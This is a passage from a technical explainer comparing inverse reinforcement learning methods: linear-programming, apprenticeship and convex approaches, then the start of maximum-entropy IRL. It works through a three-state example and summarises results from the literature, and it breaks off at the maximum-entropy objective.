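# Inverse reinforcement learning: maximum-entropy, linear-programming and adversarial methods compared

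## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead takes behaviour as input and produces a reward function. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formalised it and introduced the first algorithms for it. IRL is related to revealed preference in economics, the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose.

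The main difficulty is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Linear-programming, maximum-entropy and adversarial methods each deal with this by adding a different assumption.

### Markov decision processes

Most work on IRL models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the starting state, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities P(s' | s, a), also called the dynamics, which give the chance of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In its most general form, the reward R(s, a, s') depends on the current state, the action and the next state, while a state-only reward is written R(s).

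An MDP with three states is enough to illustrate most of the important points. The states A, B and C have state-only rewards of 0, 1 and 2. From any state, action a always leads to A, action b to B and action c to C. The discount factor is 0.5.

A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, so an agent that stays in C forever has a return of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4.

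A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It is a complete description of how an agent behaves. The agent whose behaviour the learner observes is the demonstrator, though many papers say "expert". Two quantities measure how good a policy is. The state value is the return an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s ]

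The action value is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and only then follows π:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ V^π(s') ]

The advantage of action a in state s is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). For the policy "always press c", the value of C is 4, the value of B is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, and the value of A is 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.

It often helps to separate where a policy goes from what it earns there. The occupancy measure does this by counting the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair:

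ρ^π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Start the machine in A and press c forever. The pair (A, c) gets a count of 1, from the first step, and (C, c) gets 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is also 1. Multiply each count by its reward and add up, and the result is the return: 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, this splits the evaluation of a policy into a step that does not involve the reward at all and a step that is linear in it. (Some authors multiply the counts by 1 − γ so that they sum to one and form a probability distribution.)

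Real problems have far too many states for a separate reward in each, so many methods describe situations by a short list of features φ(s, a), such as a car's speed or its distance from the car ahead, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R = w·φ. The feature expectations of a policy are its expected discounted feature totals:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The return is then w·μ(π). If the machine's three features are "is in A", "is in B" and "is in C", pressing c forever from A has feature expectations (1, 0, 1). With weights (0, 1, 2), this gives a return of 2.

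### Hard-optimal and soft-optimal behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a "behavioural model", and every IRL method needs one.

The simplest model is that the demonstrator never errs. A hard-optimal policy always takes an action of highest value. Its values satisfy

V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s, a), with Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ V*(s') ]

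In state A of the machine, the optimal action values are 1 for button a, 1.5 for b and 2 for c. The differences between these values are the same in B and C because each button works the same way in every state. A hard-optimal demonstrator therefore always presses c.

People are not like this, and a single slip by the demonstrator is something the hard-optimal model cannot account for. The usual alternative adds a bonus for randomness. The agent maximises

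E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

where H = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of its choice, which is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight α is 1 from here on unless a different value appears.

The best policy for this objective has a simple form, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof. Fix a state and write q(a) for the probability of each action. The agent wants to maximise Σₐ q(a) Q(s, a) + H(q) subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to q(a) to zero gives

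Q(s, a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0

where η is the multiplier for the constraint. So log q(a) equals Q(s, a) minus a constant that is the same for every action, and q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s, a). Putting this back into the objective gives its maximum, the soft value of the state. The full set of equations is

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ V(s') ]

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

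These equations replace the maximum in the hard-optimal equations with a smoothed maximum. A policy that satisfies them is soft-optimal. Such a policy gives every action some probability, with higher probability for better actions.

For the three-state machine, the equations can be solved by hand. The buttons do the same thing in every state, so the soft value of a state must be its own reward plus some constant K that all three states share. Pressing the button that leads to state x then has the soft action value

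Q(s, x) = R(s) + 0.5 × ( R(x) + K )

Neither R(s) nor 0.5 × K depends on the button, so both cancel when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. What remains is a probability proportional to exp(0.5 × R(x)). The 0.5 is the discount factor, and it appears because the reward of the destination arrives one step after the press. The three weights are exp(0) = 1, exp(0.5) = 1.649 and exp(1) = 2.718, which add up to 5.367. Dividing each by the total gives the last column of the table. (K works out at 2 log 5.367, or 3.361.)

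| Button | Leads to | Hard action value in A | Hard-optimal probability | Soft action value in A | Soft-optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.68 | 0.186 |
| b | B | 1.5 | 0 | 2.18 | 0.307 |
| c | C | 2.0 | 1 | 2.68 | 0.506 |

The probabilities in the last column add up to 0.999 because of rounding. Because the soft-optimal demonstrator acts partly at random, its expected return from A is only 0.307 × 1 + 0.506 × 2 = 1.32, compared with 2 for the hard-optimal demonstrator and 1 for someone who presses buttons at random.

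How randomly a soft-optimal demonstrator behaves depends on the size of the rewards relative to α. With α = 0.1, a soft-optimal demonstrator using the same machine presses c about 99.3% of the time. As α approaches zero, soft-optimal behaviour becomes hard-optimal.

Probably nobody believes that people literally maximise reward plus entropy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the entropy bonus as a way to model poor actions as random mistakes, so that no recorded demonstration is impossible under the model. Skalse and Abate offer a more psychological reading. Suppose a traveller can take a direct train or a route with several changes that is slightly faster unless she misses a connection. A perfect planner might take the faster route, but somebody who knows that she makes mistakes may well prefer the direct train. An entropy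 bonus roughly captures that preference for plans that tolerate errors. Econometricians derived the same formula from models in which the agent always picks the best option, but each option's payoff includes a random private shock that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that the two accounts predict identical choice probabilities if the shocks follow a suitable Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but skewed, so no amount of recorded behaviour could distinguish them.

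Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, also makes action probabilities proportional to exponentials of action values, but it uses the hard-optimal values Q* instead of the soft ones. The agent acts noisily now but values actions as if it would act optimally later. The two models generally differ, but they coincide on the machine because the differences in value between buttons are 0.5 under both.

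### The inverse problem and its many answers

In IRL, the learner has an MDP without its reward function, and either the demonstrator's policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). It has to find a reward function that "best explains" that behaviour (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Classical methods also assume that the learner knows the dynamics, but others do not.

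The problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single reward. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero, so every policy is hard-optimal, including the demonstrator's. A reward of 7 everywhere also makes every policy hard-optimal. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that such degenerate rewards are consistent with the demonstrated behaviour.

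The soft-optimal model does not have this problem. With zero reward, it predicts that the demonstrator presses each button a third of the time, so a long enough record of presses at rates of 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506 would rule out zero reward. But neither model can rule out a second family of alternatives.

Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and define a new reward

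R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. Its original use was to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning by giving an agent hints along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is and whatever the dynamics are. The proof takes a few lines, and *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on robotic manipulation, writes them out. Add up the discounted extra terms along any trajectory for T steps:

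Σₜ γᵗ ( γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ) = ( γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ) + ( γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) ) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) and −Φ(s₀). As T grows, the first term goes to zero, because γᵀ does and Φ is bounded on a finite set of states. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to the return of every policy from a given starting state. It also subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the ranking of the actions does not change.

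The same argument covers the soft-optimal case. Shaping leaves the entropy bonus unchanged, so it shifts the objective by the same constant for every policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains this in terms of the action scores inside the exponentials. Shaping shifts all the scores in a state by the same amount, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

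Shaping can make a reward look very different from the original. On the machine, let Φ be 4 in state C and 0 in A and B. The new rewards are:

| From | Press a (to A) | Press b (to B) | Press c (to C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Staying in C now gives a reward of 0 at every step, while staying in B gives 1. In state C, the optimal action values are −1 for button a, −0.5 for b and 0 for c, so the gaps between them are the same as under the true reward. The hard-optimal demonstrator therefore still always presses c, and the soft-optimal one still presses the three buttons with the probabilities in the earlier table. Their behaviour in C is unchanged even though the new reward table, read as a list of the agent's likes, would suggest that it prefers being in B.

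An agent can't exploit the shaping terms by going round in circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that individual steps around a loop can carry positive bonuses, but their discounted sum still reduces to the same boundary term. For example, an agent that shuttles between A and C gets a bonus of 2 on each trip to C and a penalty of 4 on each trip back. With discounting, the total is 2 − 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 and so on, which sums to zero, as it should when Φ(A) = 0.

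The 1999 theorem also has a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies whatever the dynamics and starting reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) concludes from this that an IRL learner cannot in general use demonstrations from an optimal agent to distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, unless it restricts the rewards it considers. If the dynamics are fixed, even more rewards fit the demonstrations under the hard-optimal model.

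Demonstrations that don't cover every state add to the ambiguity. Gleave and Toyer note that many rewards differ in their best policy only in states that the demonstrator never visited. A hard-optimal demonstrator who starts in A presses c, arrives in C and stays there, so its trajectory doesn't show what it would do in B.

### Copying behaviour and recovering a reward

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. If the aim is only to reproduce the demonstrator's performance, the true reward may be unnecessary, because a wrong reward can still lead to the right behaviour. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w. Any policy π whose feature expectations μ(π) match the demonstrator's then earns the same return, w·μ(π), whatever the weights are. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents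 an IRL-based algorithm that finds a policy performing close to the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's unknown reward, though Abbeel and Ng say that it may never recover that reward.

One reason to infer a reward rather than just copy a policy is that environments change. Suppose the machine is rewired so that button a leads to C and button c leads to A. A copied policy of always pressing c now keeps the agent in A forever, with a return of 0. An agent that has the true reward can compute a new policy, press a, and get a return of 2 again. Arora and Doshi attribute to Russell the general point that even a small change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and at most needs extending to new states. The agent in this example has the true reward, and it is much less certain that a reward inferred from demonstrations would work as well.

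The other reason to infer a reward is that the reward itself may be of interest. Ng and Russell already listed the study of natural systems, such as animals, alongside the training of machines. In Kang's examples from the social sciences, a labour economist wants to learn workers' preferences from their choices between job offers, and a health researcher wants to measure how physicians trade risk against benefit. In such work, a shaped reward that predicts every choice correctly can still be wrong because it misstates what the person cares about. Skalse and Abate distinguish the two purposes explicitly and focus mainly on the second, which requires the inferred preferences to match the real ones as closely as possible.

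Engineers often have a task that people do well but nobody can quite write down as a reward. Arora and Doshi describe a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might award +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for each that does the opposite. This reward covers one aspect of a good merge but omits leaving a safe gap in front and behind. Each omission requires another term with its own weight. In one well-known application, researchers instead used IRL to infer a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used those preferences to train a helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

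The two aims also need different measures of success. Comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number is a poor test, since the shaped table above differs from the true rewards in most entries but describes the same behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is not much better, because a single wrong action at a critical moment can ruin a task. Arora and Doshi therefore favour inverse learning error, which is the value lost, under the true reward, by following the learned reward's optimal policy instead of the demonstrator's. If a learned reward led an agent to stay in A, the error from that state would be 2. Calculating the error requires the true reward, so the measure works only on test problems where the experimenter wrote the reward. It also tests behaviour in only one environment, where a shaped reward has an error of zero.

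## Linear programming: the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal

Linear-programming methods, introduced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the demonstrator is hard-optimal. They consider only rewards under which no action is better than the demonstrator's, then select one by favouring clear, simple rewards. A linear program is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns, and standard software solves it reliably.

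### The condition for optimality

Ng and Russell begin with the easiest case, a finite MDP in which the reward depends only on the state and the learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's full policy π. With m states, the unknown reward R and the state values V are vectors of length m. P_π is the m × m matrix of transition probabilities under π, so row s gives the probability of each next state when the demonstrator acts in state s. P_a is the corresponding matrix when the agent takes action a in every state.

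Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation in a few lines. Under π, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

V = R + γP_πV, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse always exists when γ is below 1. The entry in row s and column s' of the inverse is the expected discounted number of visits that the demonstrator makes to s' after starting in s.

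The policy is optimal exactly when the demonstrator's action has the highest action value in every state. With a state-only reward, R(s) is the same for every action in s, so it drops out of the comparison, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of robotics lecture slides, writes out separately. The factor γ drops out too, leaving

P_πV ≥ P_aV for every other action a

where the inequality must hold in every row. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

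(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

For one state, each row compares the expected return from following the demonstrator throughout with the return from taking action a once and following the demonstrator afterwards. The condition requires that the single departure never gives a higher return. If this holds in every state, V satisfies the hard-optimal equations, so the demonstrator's policy is optimal. The policy and the dynamics are fixed, so the coefficients of R are known numbers and the condition is linear in R.

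For a demonstrator who always presses c on the three-state machine, the matrix (I − 0.5P_c)⁻¹ has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2). Every row of P_c − P_a is (−1, 0, 1), because pressing c leads to C and pressing a leads to A. Multiplying P_c − P_a by the inverse matrix gives (−1, 0, 1) in every row again, so the condition for button a is R(C) ≥ R(A) in all three states. The condition for button b is R(C) ≥ R(B).

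The true reward (0, 1, 2) satisfies this condition, but so do (0, 0, 0), (7, 7, 7) and (−5, 1, 1). The condition allows every reward that makes the demonstrator optimal, so Ng and Russell needed a criterion for choosing one.

### Choosing one reward

Their program is:

maximise Σₛ min over a ≠ π(s) of [ (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ]ₛ − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every state s

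The sum of minima is the margin, which adds up, over all states, the gap in expected next-state value between the demonstrator's action and the next-best action. A reward that is the same everywhere has a margin of zero, so maximising the margin steers the solution away from such rewards. *Learning from humans*, an explainer on IRL in The Gradient, describes the aim as finding a reward that clearly distinguishes the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives.

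Doubling a reward doubles its margin, so without the bound R_max the program would have no maximum. Zhu and colleagues tell users to pick any positive number for R_max, since it changes the size of the rewards but not which states have a reward.

The last term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute rewards multiplied by a weight λ. It favours rewards that are zero in most states. The penalty grows by λ for each unit of reward, however much reward the state already has, so a state's reward is exactly zero if each unit would add less than λ to the margin. A larger λ leaves fewer states with a nonzero reward.

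Ng and Russell present the margin and the penalty as heuristics, and neither follows from the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell expected other heuristics to be useful too.

The problem, which has a minimum inside a maximum, can be rewritten as a linear program, though Juneja (2020) could not see how when reviewing the paper. The rewritten problem adds a variable tₛ for each state, requires it to be no larger than any of that state's gaps, and maximises the sum of the tₛ. At the optimum, each tₛ equals the smallest gap for its state. Absolute values can be handled similarly. In Zhu and colleagues' version, m states and k actions give 2mk inequalities, so the three-state machine has 18.

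### The answer for the three-state machine

Set R_max to 1. The gaps are R(C) − R(A) for button a and R(C) − R(B) for button b, and they are the same in all three states. The program therefore maximises

3 × ( R(C) − max(R(A), R(B)) ) − λ ( |R(A)| + |R(B)| + |R(C)| )

Raising R(C) by one unit adds 3 to the margin and λ to the penalty, so it improves the objective as long as λ is below 3. Lowering R(A) alone adds nothing to the margin, because B is then the next-best destination and the gap to B has not changed. Lowering R(A) and R(B) together by one unit each adds 3 to the margin and 2λ to the penalty, so it improves the objective only when λ is below 1.5.

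| Penalty weight λ | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 6 − 3λ |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 − λ |
| Above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B must be equal in every row. Neither can be positive at the optimum, because lowering the higher one would widen the margin and reduce the penalty. If one were lower than the other, raising it to match would reduce the penalty without changing the margin. When λ is zero there is no penalty, but maximizing the margin alone sets both to −1.

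The true reward puts B halfway between A and C, but a demonstrator who always presses c gives no evidence of that. The reward (0, 0, 1) ties A and B because the program is biased toward simple rewards. If button c broke, an agent with this reward would have no reason to choose B over A.

The cut-off at 3 agrees with a general formula. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind has a critical λ at or above which zero reward is optimal, and they calculate it from the slopes of the margin at R = 0. They recommend searching for a λ slightly below this value. Such a λ gives (0, 0, 1) on the machine.

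The thresholds also depend on how the margin is defined. In the university lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) presents a variant that adds up the gaps to all the other actions instead of using only the gap to the next-best one. This variant gives the same two non-zero answers for the machine, but the thresholds are 3 and 6.

### Large state spaces and recorded trajectories

The program above needs a variable for every state, which is impossible when states are continuous. Ng and Russell's second version writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, R = w·φ. If Vᵢ(s) is the value of following the demonstrator's policy when φᵢ is the whole reward, then V(s) = Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(s), which is linear in the weights. The unknowns are now the weights, one per feature.

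Two difficulties remain. Infinitely many states mean infinitely many constraints, so the program checks only a finite sample of states. And the chosen features may be too crude for any useful weights to make the demonstrator exactly optimal. Ng and Russell therefore replaced the strict constraints with a penalty:

maximise Σ over sampled s of min over a ≠ π(s) of p( E[V(s') | π(s)] − E[V(s') | a] ), subject to |wᵢ| ≤ 1

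where p(x) = x when x is positive and p(x) = 2x when x is negative. A state in which some other action looks better than the demonstrator's now costs twice as much as an equally large gap in the right direction would earn.

In the third version, the learner does not know the demonstrator's policy. It has only recorded trajectories and a way to simulate other policies. In the procedure The Gradient describes, the learner first estimates the demonstrator's return for each feature by averaging over the recordings, and that of a randomly generated candidate policy by averaging over simulations. A linear program then finds the feature weights for which the demonstrator's return most exceeds the candidate's. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm computes the best policy for those weights, that policy is added to the list of candidates, and the process repeats.

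Suppose the first candidate on the machine always presses a. Starting from A, its feature expectations are (2, 0, 0) and the demonstrator's are (1, 0, 1), so the program maximises w_C − w_A. This gives A a weight of −1 and C a weight of 1, but leaves B's weight undetermined. If the solver sets B's weight to 1, pressing b forever is as good as pressing c and may become the second candidate. The program then maximises (w_C − w_A) + (w_C − w_B), which gives the weights (−1, −1, 1). If the solver had instead set B's weight to 0 in the first round, the best policy would have matched the demonstrator, and the procedure could have stopped with B's weight higher than A's.

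Parr judged this version not very practical or efficient, but an important first step. Every round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm kept the loop but replaced the linear program with a quadratic one, which limits the overall length of the weight vector instead of each weight separately. This change let them prove that the number of rounds grows roughly as k log k for k features.

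Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on small problems. In a grid world with a reward in only one square, the estimated reward became simpler as λ increased, as the L1 term should ensure. Another test used the mountain-car problem, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill in as few steps as possible. The car's state is its position and velocity, and the standard reward is −1 for every step before it arrives. According to *irl slides*, notes on a later reimplementation, the original experiment used 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped features of position and divided the state space into a 120 × 120 grid to obtain a model of the dynamics. The program then compared actions in 5,000 states, with the penalty factor set to 2. The choice of features helped the learner considerably, because the true reward also depends only on position and the program could not have attributed the car's behaviour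 to a reward for speed.

### Solving for a policy instead of a reward

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) uses linear programs for a different purpose, to match the demonstrator's performance, which was also Abbeel and Ng's aim. The learner, called the apprentice, never has to commit to an estimate of the true reward.

The linear-programming method assumes that the true reward is a weighted average of known basis rewards R¹, …, Rᵏ, with weights that are at least zero and sum to 1. Ruling out negative weights means the user must already know which direction of each basis reward is good. If the basis rewards for driving are "no collision", "on the road" and "fast", the method assumes that all three are good, and only their relative importance is unknown. A user who doesn't want to assume this much can add the negative of each basis reward to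 the list.

The unknowns in the program are the entries x(s, a) of an occupancy measure. With d₀(s) for the probability of starting in s, and V̂ⁱ for the demonstrator's estimated return under basis reward i, the program is:

maximise B

subject to

B ≤ Σ Rⁱ(s, a) x(s, a) − V̂ⁱ for every basis reward i

Σₐ x(s, a) = d₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s', a') x(s', a') for every state s

x(s, a) ≥ 0

The equations in the middle are the Bellman flow constraints, which require the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Any x that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy, which the apprentice recovers by dividing x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in state s.

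B is the apprentice's smallest lead over the demonstrator across the basis rewards. The lead under the true reward is a weighted average of those leads, so it is at least B, whatever the weights are. The apprentice could always choose the demonstrator's own policy, so B can't be negative except through errors in estimating the demonstrator's returns.

Earlier apprenticeship algorithms returned a probability distribution over several policies, and the agent drew one at the start and followed it throughout. Syed and colleagues' linear program returns a single policy. They also showed how to convert any such distribution into a single policy with the same expected return by averaging the policies' occupancy measures.

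They compared their program with Syed and Schapire's earlier multiplicative-weights algorithm, which repeatedly solves the MDP and shifts weight towards the basis rewards on which the apprentice lags behind the demonstrator. The test problems were grid worlds in which each move had a 30% chance of sending the agent to a random state. Each grid was divided into square regions, with one basis reward per region, and the demonstrator was optimal. The table gives the average time over 10 trials to find a policy with at least 95% of the value of the demonstrator's. For the older algorithm, the times are those with the faster of the two standard solvers.

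| Grid | Regions | Multiplicative weights (seconds) | Linear program (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.78 | 1.46 |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 85.26 | 30.52 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,469.56 | 588.60 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402.10 | 11.14 |

The linear program was faster throughout, but the hundredfold difference appeared only with thousands of basis rewards. With 64 regions, it was 2.5 to 7 times as fast.

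A driving simulator gave a less favourable result. Syed and colleagues built three demonstrators, each of them optimal for one of speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and mediocre at the other two. They then scored the apprentices under 10,000 randomly drawn weightings. The linear program's apprentice beat its demonstrator each time, averaging 8.84 against 8.25 for the fast driver, 7.26 against 6.32 for the one that avoided collisions, and 8.12 against 7.49 for the one that stayed on the road. But the older algorithm did better still, with 9.83, 8.76 and 9.74. (These averages are too high for weights that sum to 1, so the random weights were probably not rescaled.)

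Syed and colleagues attribute the gap to ties, which can arise in the three-state machine. Suppose one basis reward is 1 only in C and the other is 1 in both B and C, so that weighting them equally gives half the true reward. A mistaken demonstrator starts in A and always presses b, which earns 0 on the first basis reward and 1 on the second. Always pressing c earns 1 on both, so its leads over the demonstrator are 1 and 0. Copying the demonstrator gives leads of 0 and 0. The smaller lead is 0 for both policies, so the program ranks them equally and may return either, although pressing c earns twice as much under the true reward.

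### Newer convex programs

For years the linear-programming approach attracted less attention than its successors, but several recent papers have returned to it. To make Ng and Russell's original program easy to use, Zhu and colleagues rewrote it in a form that CVXPY, a free Python package for convex optimisation, accepts directly. The code is about thirty lines long. Their intended users include psychologists and neuroscientists who estimate what an animal or a person finds rewarding and then use the estimate in further analyses.

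Zhu and colleagues tested the linear program on a 16 × 16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move, giving it the true optimal policy, λ = 2 and a reward bound of 100. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 means proportional, and a random reward would score around 0). The best policy for the recovered reward matched the true one in 94% of states. The constraints guarantee that the demonstrator's policy is optimal for the recovered reward, so the other 6% should be ties or near-ties between actions. Solving took 1.65 seconds. The researchers believe other IRL algorithms generally need minutes on a grid of that size, but they did not run those algorithms for comparison.

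Zhu and colleagues also dealt with demonstrators who pursue one goal after another. In their example, a snake on a 48 × 48 grid chases a single rewarded square, which moves each time the snake reaches it. No fixed reward explains the whole path, and the original program would probably return a reward of zero. The modified program splits the recording at the moments when the goal changes and estimates a separate reward for each part, requiring optimality only among the states visited in that part. In the experiment, they gave the program these moments, but a user with real data would need another method to find them.

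A second line of work treats IRL as inverse optimisation, the general problem of finding an objective that makes an observed decision optimal. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies Ng and Russell's program in the same way. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start from the linear program that computes an optimal occupancy measure. A standard theorem about linear programs, complementary slackness, then tells them when a given occupancy measure is optimal. Translated from their costs into rewards, the theorem requires some list of values V such that

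V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') for every state and action

with equality for every pair that the demonstrator actually visits. This is linear in R and V together. It covers demonstrators who randomise between equally good actions, and it doesn't need a known action in states that the demonstrator never reaches.

Among the rewards that satisfy these conditions, Junca and Leiva choose the one closest to a prior belief about the reward. Suppose someone believes the machine's rewards are (0, 2, 1) and then watches the demonstrator press c. The belief violates R(C) ≥ R(B), and the nearest reward in squared distance that satisfies this condition is (0, 1.5, 1.5). A belief of (0, 1, 1.5) would have needed no correction. Only the prior breaks the tie between A and B, so no number of presses of c would correct a wrong belief about which is better.

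Junca and Leiva relax the problem to allow for a demonstrator who may not be optimal. They look for a reward function near the prior and a policy that is optimal for it and does at least as well as the demonstrator under it. This gives a game in which the policy is chosen to increase its reward relative to the demonstrator's, while the reward function is chosen to reduce that advantage, with a penalty for straying from the prior. Without the penalty, the game reduces to the usual apprenticeship learning problem. They solve it with small updates from random samples and prove bounds on how fast the procedure converges.

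*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) applies the same conditions to problems with continuous states and actions, such as controlling a robot arm or a car. The linear program then has infinitely many unknowns and constraints. The paper adds a linear equation that rules out trivial rewards, restricts the unknown functions to weighted sums of chosen features, and enforces the constraints only at randomly sampled points. Theorems on randomly sampled constraints then bound the probability that the solution is far from satisfying the rest. The method requires dynamics and costs that vary smoothly. It never solves the ordinary reinforcement learning problem in an inner loop, the step that takes the most computation in many IRL methods for continuous spaces. A later section covers how many samples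 the guarantees require.

### The case for assuming optimality

Supporters of these methods value convexity above all. In a convex problem every local optimum is a global one, so a solver can't get stuck at a worse solution that depends on where it started. Dong lists certificates of global optimality among the advantages of linear programs. Zhu and colleagues note that most other formulations of IRL are not convex and yield only approximate solutions after many iterations. They argue that an answer another laboratory can't reproduce may cause serious problems for a neuroscientist whose next experiment depends on the estimated reward. Junca and Leiva similarly criticize adversarial methods, whose non-convex training problem limits what anyone can prove about them.

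Users can also inspect the assumptions, because each one is a line in the program. A user who knows that rewards can't be negative only has to change the lower bound from −R_max to 0. Kamoutsi and colleagues add that formal guarantees matter most in systems where a failure could kill someone, and that the most successful methods in practice lack these guarantees.

Finally, the original program needs no noise model because it assumes the demonstrator is optimal. A soft-optimal model must specify how often the demonstrator errs and how the errors depend on what is at stake, and a wrong specification distorts the inferred reward. If the demonstrator really is optimal, as a well-tuned controller or a computed policy may be, there is no noise to model.

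Convexity ensures that no other reward scores higher than the solution, but several may score equally well. On the machine with λ at exactly 1.5, every reward of the form (−k, −k, 1) with k between 0 and 1 is optimal, and changing λ from slightly below 1.5 to slightly above it moves the answer from one end of that range to the other. Two laboratories with the same data will agree only if they also use the same λ, which neither the data nor the assumption of optimality determines. Leaving out a noise model also amounts to assuming that there is no noise. If the machine's demonstrator presses b even once and the learner treats that press as optimal too, the constraints force R(B) = R(C).

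## Maximum entropy: the demonstrator is assumed to choose better actions more often

Maximum-entropy methods assume that a demonstrator chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but that every action has some chance of being chosen. An occasional poor choice therefore counts as evidence about the reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the approach in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model taxi drivers' routes.

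### Matching features without adding preferences

Ziebart and colleagues started from Abbeel and Ng's result that a policy earns the demonstrator's return if it matches the demonstrator's feature expectations. But many very different behaviours can match them. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip drives in circles until reaching both totals.

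The principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with the data. Choosing it means assuming as little as possible beyond what the data require. The distribution for the driver in circles has low entropy because all the interstate driving falls on one trip, whereas a high-entropy distribution spreads it over many.

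Suppose for now that the dynamics are deterministic, so each action has only one possible result. Write φ(τ) for the feature totals along a trajectory τ, without discounting, and φ̂ for their average over the recorded trajectories. The problem is to find a probability P(τ) for every possible trajectory:

maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

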